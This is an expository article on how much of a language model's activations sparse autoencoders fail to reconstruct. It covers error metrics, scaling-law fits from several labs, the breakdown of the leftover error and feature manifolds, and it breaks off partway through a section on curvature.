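# Sparse autoencoder reconstruction error and "dark matter" at scale

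## What does a sparse autoencoder leave unexplained?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to study the inside of a language model. It takes one of the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text, and rebuilds that list as a sum of a few parts. People can often recognize what a part stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in computer code. The rebuilt list never matches the original exactly, and researchers often call the difference "dark matter". They don't yet know whether it keeps shrinking as SAEs and language models grow, or levels off above zero.

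### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, each token has an activation, a vector of numbers that is often thousands long. Most large SAEs work on activations from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck between earlier and later layers, so an error there can affect everything downstream.

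According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions for the concepts present, so it should split into recognizable parts. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A feature is a concept or property that the model represents this way.

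A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. The superposition hypothesis is that models use this room to store more features than they have dimensions. The features then interfere with one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of any overlapping feature that is present. This interference stays small if only a few features are present at a time. An SAE is meant to undo superposition and recover the separate features.

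### How an SAE works

We call the language model under study the subject model. An SAE has a dictionary of learned directions, one for each latent. The dictionary width is the number of latents, which is normally many times the number of dimensions in the activation. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SAEs with between about 16,000 and one million latents.

Given an activation x, the encoder multiplies it by a matrix and adds a bias, which yields one score per latent. A sparsity rule then sets almost all the scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving score by its latent's direction and adds up the results, plus a constant bias. In symbols:

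z = rule(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is the list of latent strengths, nearly all zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices and biases over billions of tokens to minimize a loss. The main term is always the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Any other terms depend on the sparsity rule, and researchers mostly use one of three.

- **L1 penalty.** Negative scores become zero, and the loss gains a term λ(z₁ + z₂ + …), which charges for the total strength of the active latents. This has a side effect. If a single latent points in exactly the right direction and its correct strength is a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is lowest at z = a − λ/2, so the latent always comes out too weak.
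- **TopK.** The SAE keeps the k largest scores and zeroes the rest. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, used this rule at OpenAI because it fixes the number of active latents in advance. The loss needs no penalty on strength, and the shrinkage goes away.
- **JumpReLU.** Each latent has a learned threshold. Scores above it pass through unchanged and scores below it become zero. The loss charges λ for each active latent, however strong, and the number of active latents can differ from token to token.

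### Measuring the leftover

Whatever the rule, every activation splits into two pieces:

activation = reconstruction + error, or x = x̂ + e

Two numbers summarize an SAE's performance. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token (k in a TopK SAE). The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the SAE's squared error divided by the variance of the activations, which is the squared error of always predicting the average activation. Gao and colleagues report the same kind of measure as "normalized MSE".

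In a toy example of the arithmetic, the data set has two tokens, each token's activation has three numbers, and the average activation is (0, 0, 0).

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (3, 1, 2) | (−3, −1, −2) |
| Reconstruction | (3, 0, 2) | (−3, 0, 0) |
| Error | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, −2) |
| Squared error | 1 | 5 |
| Squared distance from the average | 14 | 14 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |

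The FVU is (1 + 5) / (14 + 14), or about 0.21, so the SAE explains 79% of the variance, with an L0 of 1.5. For comparison, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance, so its FVU was at most 0.35.

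FVU weights each direction by its variance, so one dominant direction can hide poor reconstruction of the rest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this happens in many models because a few dimensions have unusually large values. In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, which the SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. The SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses 33% of the variance in the other directions. The effect is milder in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which SAE researchers use heavily. Their dominant directions hold 78% and 70% of the variance, so FVU understates the error in the other directions by a factor of roughly three to five.

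FVU also counts all error the same way, whether or not the subject model uses the missing information. Researchers measure the error's effect on the model by splicing, which means replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction during a forward pass, and then checking how much worse the model's next-token predictions become.

### Why L0 has to be held fixed

An SAE with more active latents uses more numbers to describe each activation, so its reconstruction error falls even if its dictionary is no better. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as k, the number of active latents, approaches the number of dimensions in the activation. For example, a thousand linearly independent directions can reconstruct any thousand-dimensional vector, regardless of what the directions mean.

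The effect is large well before that point. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports an error of 3.34 for a JumpReLU SAE with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 19 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Making the dictionary sixteen times wider at the same L0 reduced the error to 2.69, while keeping the narrow dictionary and doubling L0 to 38 reduced it to 2.62. Small mismatches in L0 matter too. Among the SAEs with an L0 of roughly 160, the widest dictionary looks no better than the narrowest, with an error of 1.35 against 1.34, but it had only 125 active latents on average, compared with 155 for the narrowest.

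Comparing SAEs of different widths at the same L0 is not entirely fair either. Gao and colleagues note that a wider dictionary is a looser information bottleneck. With one active latent, a choice among 1,024 latents carries 10 bits, while a choice among about a million carries about 20. At the same L0, the wider SAE can use more bits to describe each activation, so error is almost guaranteed to fall somewhat as width increases.

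### Why zero error is not the goal

Gao and colleagues consider the extreme case of an SAE with an infinitely wide dictionary and one active latent, which would reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining any of them.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations almost perfectly without helping us understand the subject model. For example, if activations are two-dimensional, the dictionary could have 360 latents, one for each degree of the circle. Every activation would then lie within half a degree of some latent, so a single active latent would leave less than 0.01% of the activation's squared length as error. Adding more latents could make the error arbitrarily small. But these evenly spaced directions would be the same for any subject model, trained or untrained, so they don't help us understand this one.

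Training pushes real, finite dictionaries in the same direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one per color and one per shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active. Both reconstruct perfectly, and the second is sparser, but it no longer represents color and shape separately. This seems to happen in practice too. When Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the directions of an existing SAE's latents, the new SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

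Latents can also be misleading even when the reconstruction is exact. Shi and colleagues give a proof for the case where one feature appears only alongside another, as the word "short" always comes with "starts with S". The SAE can fold the "starts with S" direction into the latent for "short" and leave the general S latent off for that word. This lowers the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. Anyone using the S latent to find words that start with S will then miss "short", and they can't detect the omission from the reconstruction error. Researchers call this absorption, and Shi and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma-2-2B that behaves this way.

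A correct dictionary can even have a higher reconstruction error than an incorrect one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activations from 50 known features, with about 11 present at a time, and trained an SAE with an L0 of only 5. Its latents mixed features that tend to occur together, and its mean squared error was 2.73. An SAE they built by hand from the true features, also with an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. Training did find the true features when the L0 was 11, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

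A low reconstruction error is weak evidence that an SAE's dictionary is good, but a high error means that the SAE's description leaves out part of the activation. Interpreting the latents cannot recover that missing part.

### Two meanings of "dark matter"

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), Chris Olah used "dark matter" to describe features too rare to find. Olah compared SAEs to telescopes. Early SAEs found only the most common features, like the brightest stars, and better SAEs find rarer ones, like fainter stars, but a large share of a network's features may be so rare that no practical SAE will ever find them.

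Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use "dark matter" to mean the variance in activations that an SAE fails to explain. This is an amount of error, whereas Olah's dark matter is a number of features. The two overlap, since a feature that the SAE has not learned can leave a gap in the reconstruction. Engels and colleagues count such "absent features" as one part of the error, alongside linear error, which a linear map of the activation can predict, and nonlinear error, which it cannot.

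A concept with no latent of its own may still be in an SAE's reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which an SAE could represent with one latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state". Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, likewise warn against taking an inactive latent as evidence that the information is absent.

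Rare features also contribute little to the variance. Suppose a feature appears on one token in a million, and the SAE does no better on that token than guessing the average activation. If the activation is of typical size, this adds about one millionth to the FVU, so an SAE could miss a vast number of such features and still have a small error. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, saw a version of this in artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. They gave four types of SAE the right width and L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

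An SAE can also have error when no feature is missing. If every latent is correct but 10% too weak, as an L1 penalty might make it, the error is 1% of the variance that those latents should explain. Noise in the activations would also count as unexplained variance, though it may contain no features.

Shi and colleagues list other quantities that go by the same name, such as the share of influence in a diagram of the model's computation that passes through SAE error. They warn that the figures are not comparable. SAE scaling curves mostly show unexplained variance, and a fall in that variance is weak evidence of how many of Olah's rare features remain.

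### Two meanings of "scale"

Scaling up an SAE usually means widening its dictionary while keeping the subject model the same. Some of the extra latents are more specific versions of existing ones, while others represent features the narrower SAE lacked. Templeton and colleagues found that a single "San Francisco" latent in their smallest SAE became two more specific latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. They also found a group of earthquake latents in the two larger SAEs with no counterpart in the smallest. Leask and colleagues tested both kinds on GPT-2 by adding latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one, one at a time. Latents unlike any in the narrower SAE tended to reduce its error, while latents that closely resembled existing ones tended to increase it because the SAE then added the same information twice.

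Reconstruction error also depends on the size of the subject model. Gao and colleagues found that, at the same k, a larger subject model needs a wider dictionary to reach the same error. For an SAE of fixed width, error will therefore tend to rise as language models grow, even if widening the dictionary always reduces it.

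## How far does the error fall as dictionaries and models grow?

At a fixed L0, wider dictionaries leave less error, but each doubling of the width reduces it by less than the last. Two teams have fitted curves to this decline, one on GPT-4 and one on Llama-3.1 8B. With 32 latents active per token, the error levels off at about 20% of the variance in the GPT-4 curve and 24% in the Llama curve.

### OpenAI's scaling laws

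Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4 and a series of smaller models with the same architecture and training setup. They took activations from the residual stream five sixths of the way through each network and rescaled them to the same length. Their largest SAE had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens.

Gao and colleagues fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict the error from the size of the SAE or the compute used to train it. The simplest is a power law, such as error = a·n^−b for a dictionary of n latents. Each doubling of n removes the same fraction of the error, so the error approaches zero as n grows. The power law fit their results substantially better when they added a constant. This constant, the floor, is the error that the formula predicts would remain however wide the dictionary became.

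The first of their two fits is for compute. They trained SAEs to reach the lowest possible error for a given amount of compute C, expressed as a fraction of the compute that went into pretraining GPT-4:

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 C^−0.084

The exponent is very small, so halving the part of the error above 0.09 takes nearly 4,000 times more compute. The formula predicts an error of about 0.15 for an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 itself (C = 1). Every SAE OpenAI trained used far less compute than that.

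For the second fit, they trained SAEs until the error stopped improving, and varied both the width n and the number of active latents k:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The fitted values are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second term doesn't contain n, so it is the floor. With k = 128, the formula simplifies to roughly

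L(n) = 2.14 n^−0.22 + 0.18

| Latents | Reducible error | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 16.8 million | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Halving the reducible part of the error takes about 23 times as many latents. The irreducible part makes up more than half of the error at 131,000 latents and more than three quarters at 16.8 million.

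Allowing more active latents lowers the floor and makes the reducible error fall faster as the dictionary grows, because η and γ are both negative. At k = 32, the floor is 0.20 and halving the reducible part takes about 70 times as many latents. At k = 512, the floor is 0.16 and halving the reducible part takes 12 times as many. The formula applies only while k is much smaller than the number of dimensions in the activation.

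The bottom two rows of the table are extrapolations. The SAEs behind the second fit had roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents. The 16-million-latent SAE can't confirm the prediction, because Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train it until its error stopped improving, so they left it out of the series.

The 0.09 in the compute formula comes from a separate fit, so it is not the floor for k = 128 either. The second formula gives a floor of about 0.16 or higher for every k from 32 to 512. Both formulas should give the same error for an SAE with unlimited compute, so the gap between 0.09 and 0.16 suggests that these experiments don't determine the floor very precisely.

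The passages were also only 64 tokens long. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because their activations contain more features, so the error on long documents could be higher.

### Why add a floor?

Gao and colleagues initially assumed that the error would fall to zero, because an SAE with an unlimited dictionary can reconstruct any activation perfectly. They added a floor for the error because the curves bent.

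The fitted curve bends only slightly in the measured range, so the conclusion that the error has a floor depends on a very small difference. At k = 128, a plain power law that matches the fitted curve at 10,000 and 100,000 latents stays within 1% of it between those widths. At 16.8 million latents, the fitted curve predicts an error of 0.23 and the power law predicts 0.19. At still larger widths, the fitted curve levels off while the power law keeps falling.

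Gao and colleagues say they don't fully understand the cause. They guess that activations are a mixture of components, some with more structure than others, and that an SAE learns the less structured ones more slowly. At the extreme, part of the activation might be pure noise. To see how the error scales on noise, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 small's activations. The exponent was −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on the real activations, so doubling the width removed about 3% of the error on noise and about 16% on GPT-2.

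With an exponent of −0.04, halving the error would take over 30 million times as many latents. The error from a component like this would keep falling, but so slowly that it would look like a floor at any width researchers could train. If the guess is right, "floor" describes the error at practical widths, which is consistent with the fact that an infinitely wide SAE has no error.

The training method also affects the curve. At an L0 of 128, Gao and colleagues found that error falls faster with width for TopK SAEs than for SAEs with an L1 penalty. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction in Qwen-2.5-7B before training and added it back afterwards, which cut the error in the other directions by 34% with the same number of active latents. In the other models they tested, the same change cut it by only 1–5%. A different training method may therefore remove part of an apparent error floor.

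### Larger subject models are harder to reconstruct

Gao and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on how the error changes as language models grow. With k fixed at 32, they trained SAEs on models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute ranged from about a millionth of GPT-4's to GPT-4's own. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. They also had a worse exponent, so each doubling of the dictionary's width removed a smaller fraction of the error. As dictionaries widen, a larger model's error therefore grows relative to a smaller model's.

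Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, also found higher error in a larger model, using a different model family. They trained TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents and k = 32 on activations from near the middle of three Qwen3 models. The error was 0.20 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.26 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Holding k at 32 might exaggerate the effect. If a larger model represents more features at once, 32 latents can cover a smaller share of them, and it would be fairer to let k grow with the model. But Delisle and Tan's measurements of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. At the middle layer, leaving out the dominant direction, an SAE with about 16,000 latents had an error of 0.26 on Gemma-2-2B with 82 latents active. An SAE of the same width had an error of 0.28 on Gemma-2-9B,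 even with 127 latents active. The larger model also had the higher error at an early layer and a late one, again with more latents active, though the difference at the late layer was tiny.

The headline FVUs for the same two middle-layer SAEs, however, are lower for the larger model (0.18) than for the smaller one (0.21). A reader relying on those figures would conclude that the larger model was easier to reconstruct.

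None of these comparisons involves a model much larger than GPT-4, and Gao and colleagues don't give a formula for how the exponent changes with the size of the subject model. It is reasonable to expect the trend to continue, but these results aren't enough to calculate the error for a model a hundred times larger.

### Anthropic's curves

Researchers at Anthropic published a scaling study in April 2024, shortly before OpenAI's. They trained SAEs on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer model, varying the number of latents and training steps to find the combination with the lowest loss for each compute budget. They reported that, on a fixed dataset, the loss fell consistently as they widened the dictionary, up to several million latents.

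Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. They found that the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute "over the ranges we tested", and they didn't report a floor. They used this trend to choose the training length for their 34-million-latent SAE.

This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, for two reasons. First, Anthropic's curves track a different quantity, a loss equal to the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty. If a wider dictionary can describe the same activation with a smaller total latent strength, the penalty and the loss fall even if the error doesn't. L0 can also change while the loss barely does. In one case, Anthropic halved the number of latents and doubled the training time, and the error and L1 penalty changed by less than 1% while L0 fell by 30%. A floor on the error at fixed L0 would therefore be hard to see in curves like these.

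The second reason is that the tested range is limited. A floor on the error would eventually flatten the loss as well, but the curve can look almost exactly like a power law over a long range before it flattens. Researchers would see "approximately a power law over the tested range" with or without a floor. Anthropic also warned that the details of the trends would probably vary with the model and the layer, and that the link between loss and the usefulness of the latents might not hold at large enough scale.

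The variance figures for Claude 3 Sonnet also don't show how much the error fell between 1 million latents and 34 million, because all three SAEs have the same bound of at least 65% of variance explained. The number of live latents grew less than those sizes suggest, since about 65% of the largest SAE's latents were dead.

Anthropic's April results include error figures for very small models, and these fit the pattern of higher error in larger subject models. With 131,072 latents and an L0 of 33, the error on the four-layer model's residual stream was 0.16. For GPT-4, OpenAI's formula gives 0.42 at the same width and nearly the same L0. The two teams used different types of SAE and different layers, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is very large.

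### Results from 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent evidence of a floor comes from Koriagin and colleagues. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, all with an average of 32 active latents, and varied the width, the length of training and the amount of distinct training data. With the longest training, the lowest errors were:

| Latents | Error | Reduction from the previous width |
|---|---|---|
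| 16,000 | 0.347 | |
| 32,000 | 0.319 | 8% |
| 64,000 | 0.297 | 7% |
| 128,000 | 0.280 | 6% |

Under a plain power law, the last column would be constant. Insufficient training could explain part of the slowdown, because the widest SAE still improved noticeably when Koriagin and colleagues doubled its training from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens. But their formula has a separate term for limited data and still gives a floor of 0.24.

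This is close to OpenAI's 0.20 for GPT-4 at the same k, but the Llama curve approaches its floor much faster. Halving the part of the error that depends on width takes about four times as many latents in the Llama fit and about 70 times as many in OpenAI's. Based on the Llama fit, an SAE with a million latents and plenty of data would be within about 0.01 of the floor. Training one would be a good test of the fit, which covers only an eightfold range of widths with a single training run per setting.

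McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with much wider dictionaries, up to about a million latents, for *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's newer suite. The suite covers five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Their plots for the 1-billion-parameter model show lower error for wider dictionaries and for higher L0. They list measuring how much SAEs miss, and how much it matters in practice, as an open problem.

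Delisle and Tan measured some of these SAEs and several older suites on the same text. The table compares a narrower and a wider SAE from each suite at roughly the same L0. The errors exclude the dominant direction.

| Suite | Subject model and layer | Latents | L0 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | GPT-2, layer 8 | 32k → 128k | 32 → 32 | 0.18 → 0.15 |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 32k → 128k | 32 → 35 | 0.38 → 0.32 |
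| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 16k → 64k | 42 → 38 | 0.30 → 0.26 |
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 16k → 128k | 127 → 110 | 0.28 → 0.23 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma-3-1B, layer 13 | 16k → 64k | 61 → 60 | 0.27 → 0.25 |

Making the dictionary four times wider removed between 9% and 17% of the error. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 predicts a 12% reduction between 32,000 and 131,000 latents at k = 32, so the released SAEs improve with width at about the expected rate. Each row has only two widths, which is too few to show whether the error has a floor.

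Most of Gemma Scope 2's apparent improvement over Gemma Scope in headline FVU comes from the dominant direction. Its 16,000-latent SAE in the table has an FVU of 0.12, while Gemma Scope's SAEs of the same width on Gemma-2-2B have FVUs of 0.24 with 42 active latents and 0.21 with 82. Without the dominant direction, the newer SAE's error is 0.27, between the older ones' 0.30 and 0.26, as its L0 would suggest. The dominant direction may also lower the reported error on larger Gemma 3 models. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (2026) gives a reconstruction error of about 14% for 16,000-latent SAEs on the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter models, but it doesn't give an L0 or correct for the dominant direction.

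The measured reconstruction error of Qwen Scope, a 2026 suite with about 65,000 latents per SAE, depends heavily on whether the test includes activations with extreme values, which the developers left out during training. When Delisle and Tan included them at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, the FVU was above 1, so the SAE did worse than always predicting the average. Removing the most extreme 0.8% lowered the FVU to 0.24 at k = 50. At layer 18, the filtered FVU was 0.33 at k = 50 and 0.28 at k = 100.

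None of these studies reports an error figure for a current flagship model. The closest are the 2024 results for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, models that are now several generations old. The newer measurements are all on much smaller models with public weights, where dictionaries are easier to train and the error is probably lower.

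## What is the remaining error made of?

Part of the error comes from features the SAE hasn't learned, and this part shrinks with a wider dictionary. The rest barely shrinks with width at the layers where researchers have measured it most closely. It might come from errors the SAE introduces, from dense or noisy activity in the subject model, or from curved structures that a few directions can't capture.

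### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which SAEs reconstruct more easily, and kept about 247,000 activations. They fitted two linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

One regression predicts the squared length of the error, ‖e‖², from the activation x. It explained between 70% and 95% of the variation at most layers, but less at the first few and last few. A linear function can predict a squared length if the error is a sum of features at right angles, each with a fixed strength. Suppose two such features have strengths 2 and 3, and x₁ and x₂ are the components of x along them. If both are present, the squared length is 4 + 9 = 13, and the linear function 2x₁ + 3x₂ also gives 2·2 + 3·3 = 13. The function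 is still correct when only one feature is present. Engels and colleagues therefore take the high scores as a sign that much of the error consists of ordinary features for which the autoencoder has no latent.

The other regression predicts the whole error vector. It explained 15% to 72% of the variance, and less for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. An error is easy to predict this way if the SAE leaves out some directions entirely, because the error in those directions equals the activation. Engels and colleagues call the predicted part linear error and the remainder nonlinear error.

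The predicted error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation, which suggests that the regression is not only correcting for shrinkage. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but if the regression corrected only for that, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1.

Engels and colleagues also compared seven SAEs on the same layer, with 16,000 to one million latents. A smaller SAE's squared error on each token, multiplied by a single constant, predicted a larger SAE's error well. Wider SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens as narrower ones, though the error is slightly lower.

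### How each part changes with width

The most detailed breakdown is for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with an L0 near 60. Engels and colleagues fitted the total error for a dictionary of W latents as

FVU(W) = 0.186 + 2.708 W^−0.317

The nonlinear error was roughly 0.122 of the variance at every width. The rest of the error is linear. Part of it shrinks as the SAE gets wider, and part of it, according to the fit, would remain at any width. Engels and colleagues attribute the shrinking part to absent features, because it is the only part of the error that falls as the SAE learns more features.

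| Latents | Absent features | Lasting linear error | Nonlinear error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.31 |
| 131,000 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.25 |
| 1 million | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.22 |

Making the dictionary 64 times wider removes almost three quarters of the error from absent features but less than a third of the total. Nonlinear error's share of the total rises from 39% to 56%. The floor of 0.186 is close to the 0.19 that Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 formula gives for 60 active latents, though the two teams used different models and types of SAE.

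The fitted floor is probably too high, because Google DeepMind didn't train the widest SAEs for long enough. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that the SAEs with about 16,000 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens and those with a million latents on 16 billion. By OpenAI's estimate of how training time grows with width, the million-latent SAEs needed about 60 billion. More training would have reduced the error of the widest SAEs, which would have lowered the fitted floor.

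### A model of the error

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues suppose that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense component, which a few directions can't represent. The dense component could be noise or some kind of nonlinear feature. If the SAE has learned only the most common features, its error has three sources:

error = absent features + dense component + introduced error

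The SAE causes the introduced error by getting the directions or strengths of its learned features slightly wrong. For example, the error from a JumpReLU latent jumps in size at the latent's threshold, and a linear map can't fit that jump.

If a linear map can recover the absent features and the dense component but none of the introduced error, then the lasting linear error of 0.064 in the table can be read as the dense component, and the nonlinear error of 0.122 as introduced error.

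Engels and colleagues tested this reading on artificial activations whose components they knew. They treated an SAE's reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known directions, as the activations and ran them through the SAE again. They switched off some latents to imitate absent features, added noise to the input to imitate the dense component, and added noise to the output to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and their estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise. The cross-correlations were only 0.10 and 0.14.

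### Is nonlinear error really different?

If linear error contains more unlearned features than nonlinear error, a new SAE should reconstruct it better. Engels and colleagues took a 16,000-latent SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. The FVU was 0.54 on the linear error and 0.59 on the nonlinear error. They also had Llama-3.1-70B write a description of each latent and use it to predict where the latent would activate. These predictions were about five percentage points better for the SAE trained on linear error.

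Both differences are in the expected direction but small. The SAE trained on nonlinear error still explained 41% of its variance, so nonlinear error seems to have a good deal of sparse structure. The SAE trained on linear error left more than half of the variance unexplained, which is a lot if linear error is mostly ordinary features.

Across 329 SAEs, the squared length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation. As the SAEs got wider, the linear error shrank while the nonlinear error stayed about the same, both on individual tokens and on average.

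Nonlinear error doesn't show that the subject model represents anything nonlinearly. SAE error is the activation minus the SAE's reconstruction, and the activation is a linear function of itself. So the nonlinear error is, apart from its sign, the part of the *reconstruction* that no linear map of the activation can produce. An SAE that always output zero would have no nonlinear error, and neither would a perfect one.

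Features missing from an SAE can also produce nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues generated activations from 100,000 random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space, with about 100 present at a time, and imitated an SAE by deleting some of these features. They added no noise or introduced error, so the nonlinear error should have been zero, but it rose and then fell as they deleted more features.

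Superposition is a likely cause. Shi and colleagues report that, in theoretical models, a linear map can read back every combination of features only if the number of dimensions grows almost as fast as the square of the number of features present. With 100 features present, that square is 10,000, well above 4,000, so some of the 0.122 could come from missing features that overlap with others. The flatness of that value is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a curve is nearly flat around its peak too.

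Engels and colleagues note that random directions imitate real activations poorly, and their method did work on the more realistic artificial data. But that data came from an SAE's own dictionary, so it would lack any structure that SAEs fail to learn.

As SAE width increased, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but it fell somewhat at the four other layers examined in these models, where there were fewer SAEs to compare. It also falls as L0 rises. The constant trend is an extrapolation beyond a million latents.

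### Do SAEs waste latents on curved features?

Some features, called feature manifolds, need several dimensions rather than the single direction assumed so far. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. An SAE can cover the circle with two pairs of opposite latents, one pair for each axis, or "tile" it with many latents that each cover a short arc. Tiling lets the SAE use fewer active latents per token, but it leaves fewer latents for other features.

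Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing N latents among features. If feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and gets nᵢ latents, the SAE minimizes

p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + …

where L(n) is the loss on a feature with n latents. This assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that features don't overlap, neither of which is quite true.

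A feature that is simply on or off needs only one latent, so a wider SAE uses its extra latents for rarer features. For feature manifolds, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss falls gradually, as n^−β, where n is the number of latents used for a manifold. They also assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α). If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its width, N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because adding latents to common manifolds reduces the loss more than learning rare features does. In one simulation with a single manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

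When β is smaller than α, the total loss falls as N^−β. If β = 0.05, halving the loss would take about a million times as many latents, so the loss curve would look as if it had reached a floor.

To measure β, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05 and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But a real feature can vary in strength as well as in position on the manifold. When they let strength vary too, by varying the distance from the center, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, because the SAEs learned the axes instead of tiling the manifold. They think this case is more realistic and call it probably the strongest argument that manifolds don't hurt scaling.

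Their evidence from real models is thin. They tried to estimate α from how often latents activate in two Gemma Scope SAEs, where frequency fell as a power law in rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. They take this to suggest an α between about 0.5 and 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is 1 + α, which would make α negative, so we can't tell from this measurement which case applies.

They also looked for tiling directly. Latents that tile a low-dimensional manifold should point in nearly the same direction as their neighbors, but few latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B did. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a near-duplicate, and in the one they inspected, every duplicate was dead. Nearly parallel latents were more common in an SAE for Inception-v1, an image model, but these could be duplicates rather than tiles.

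*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports stronger evidence of tiling. It describes many curved manifolds in a pretrained language model and SAE latents that specialize in different parts of them. It also notes that similarity between latents' directions isn't enough to identify a manifold, so the lack of near-duplicates in Gemma Scope doesn't rule out tiling. But an SAE that tiles a manifold can still reconstruct it well, so tiling is a better explanation for missing rare features than for a large amount of unexplained variance.

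### Does curvature create a floor?

Zaher and colleagues tested whether the shape of the activations explains why some layers are harder to reconstruct. They measured 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. On separate text, they estimated two main properties of each layer's activations, intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways an activation can change locally. Curvature is how quickly the activations depart from a flat surface as the neighborhood grows.

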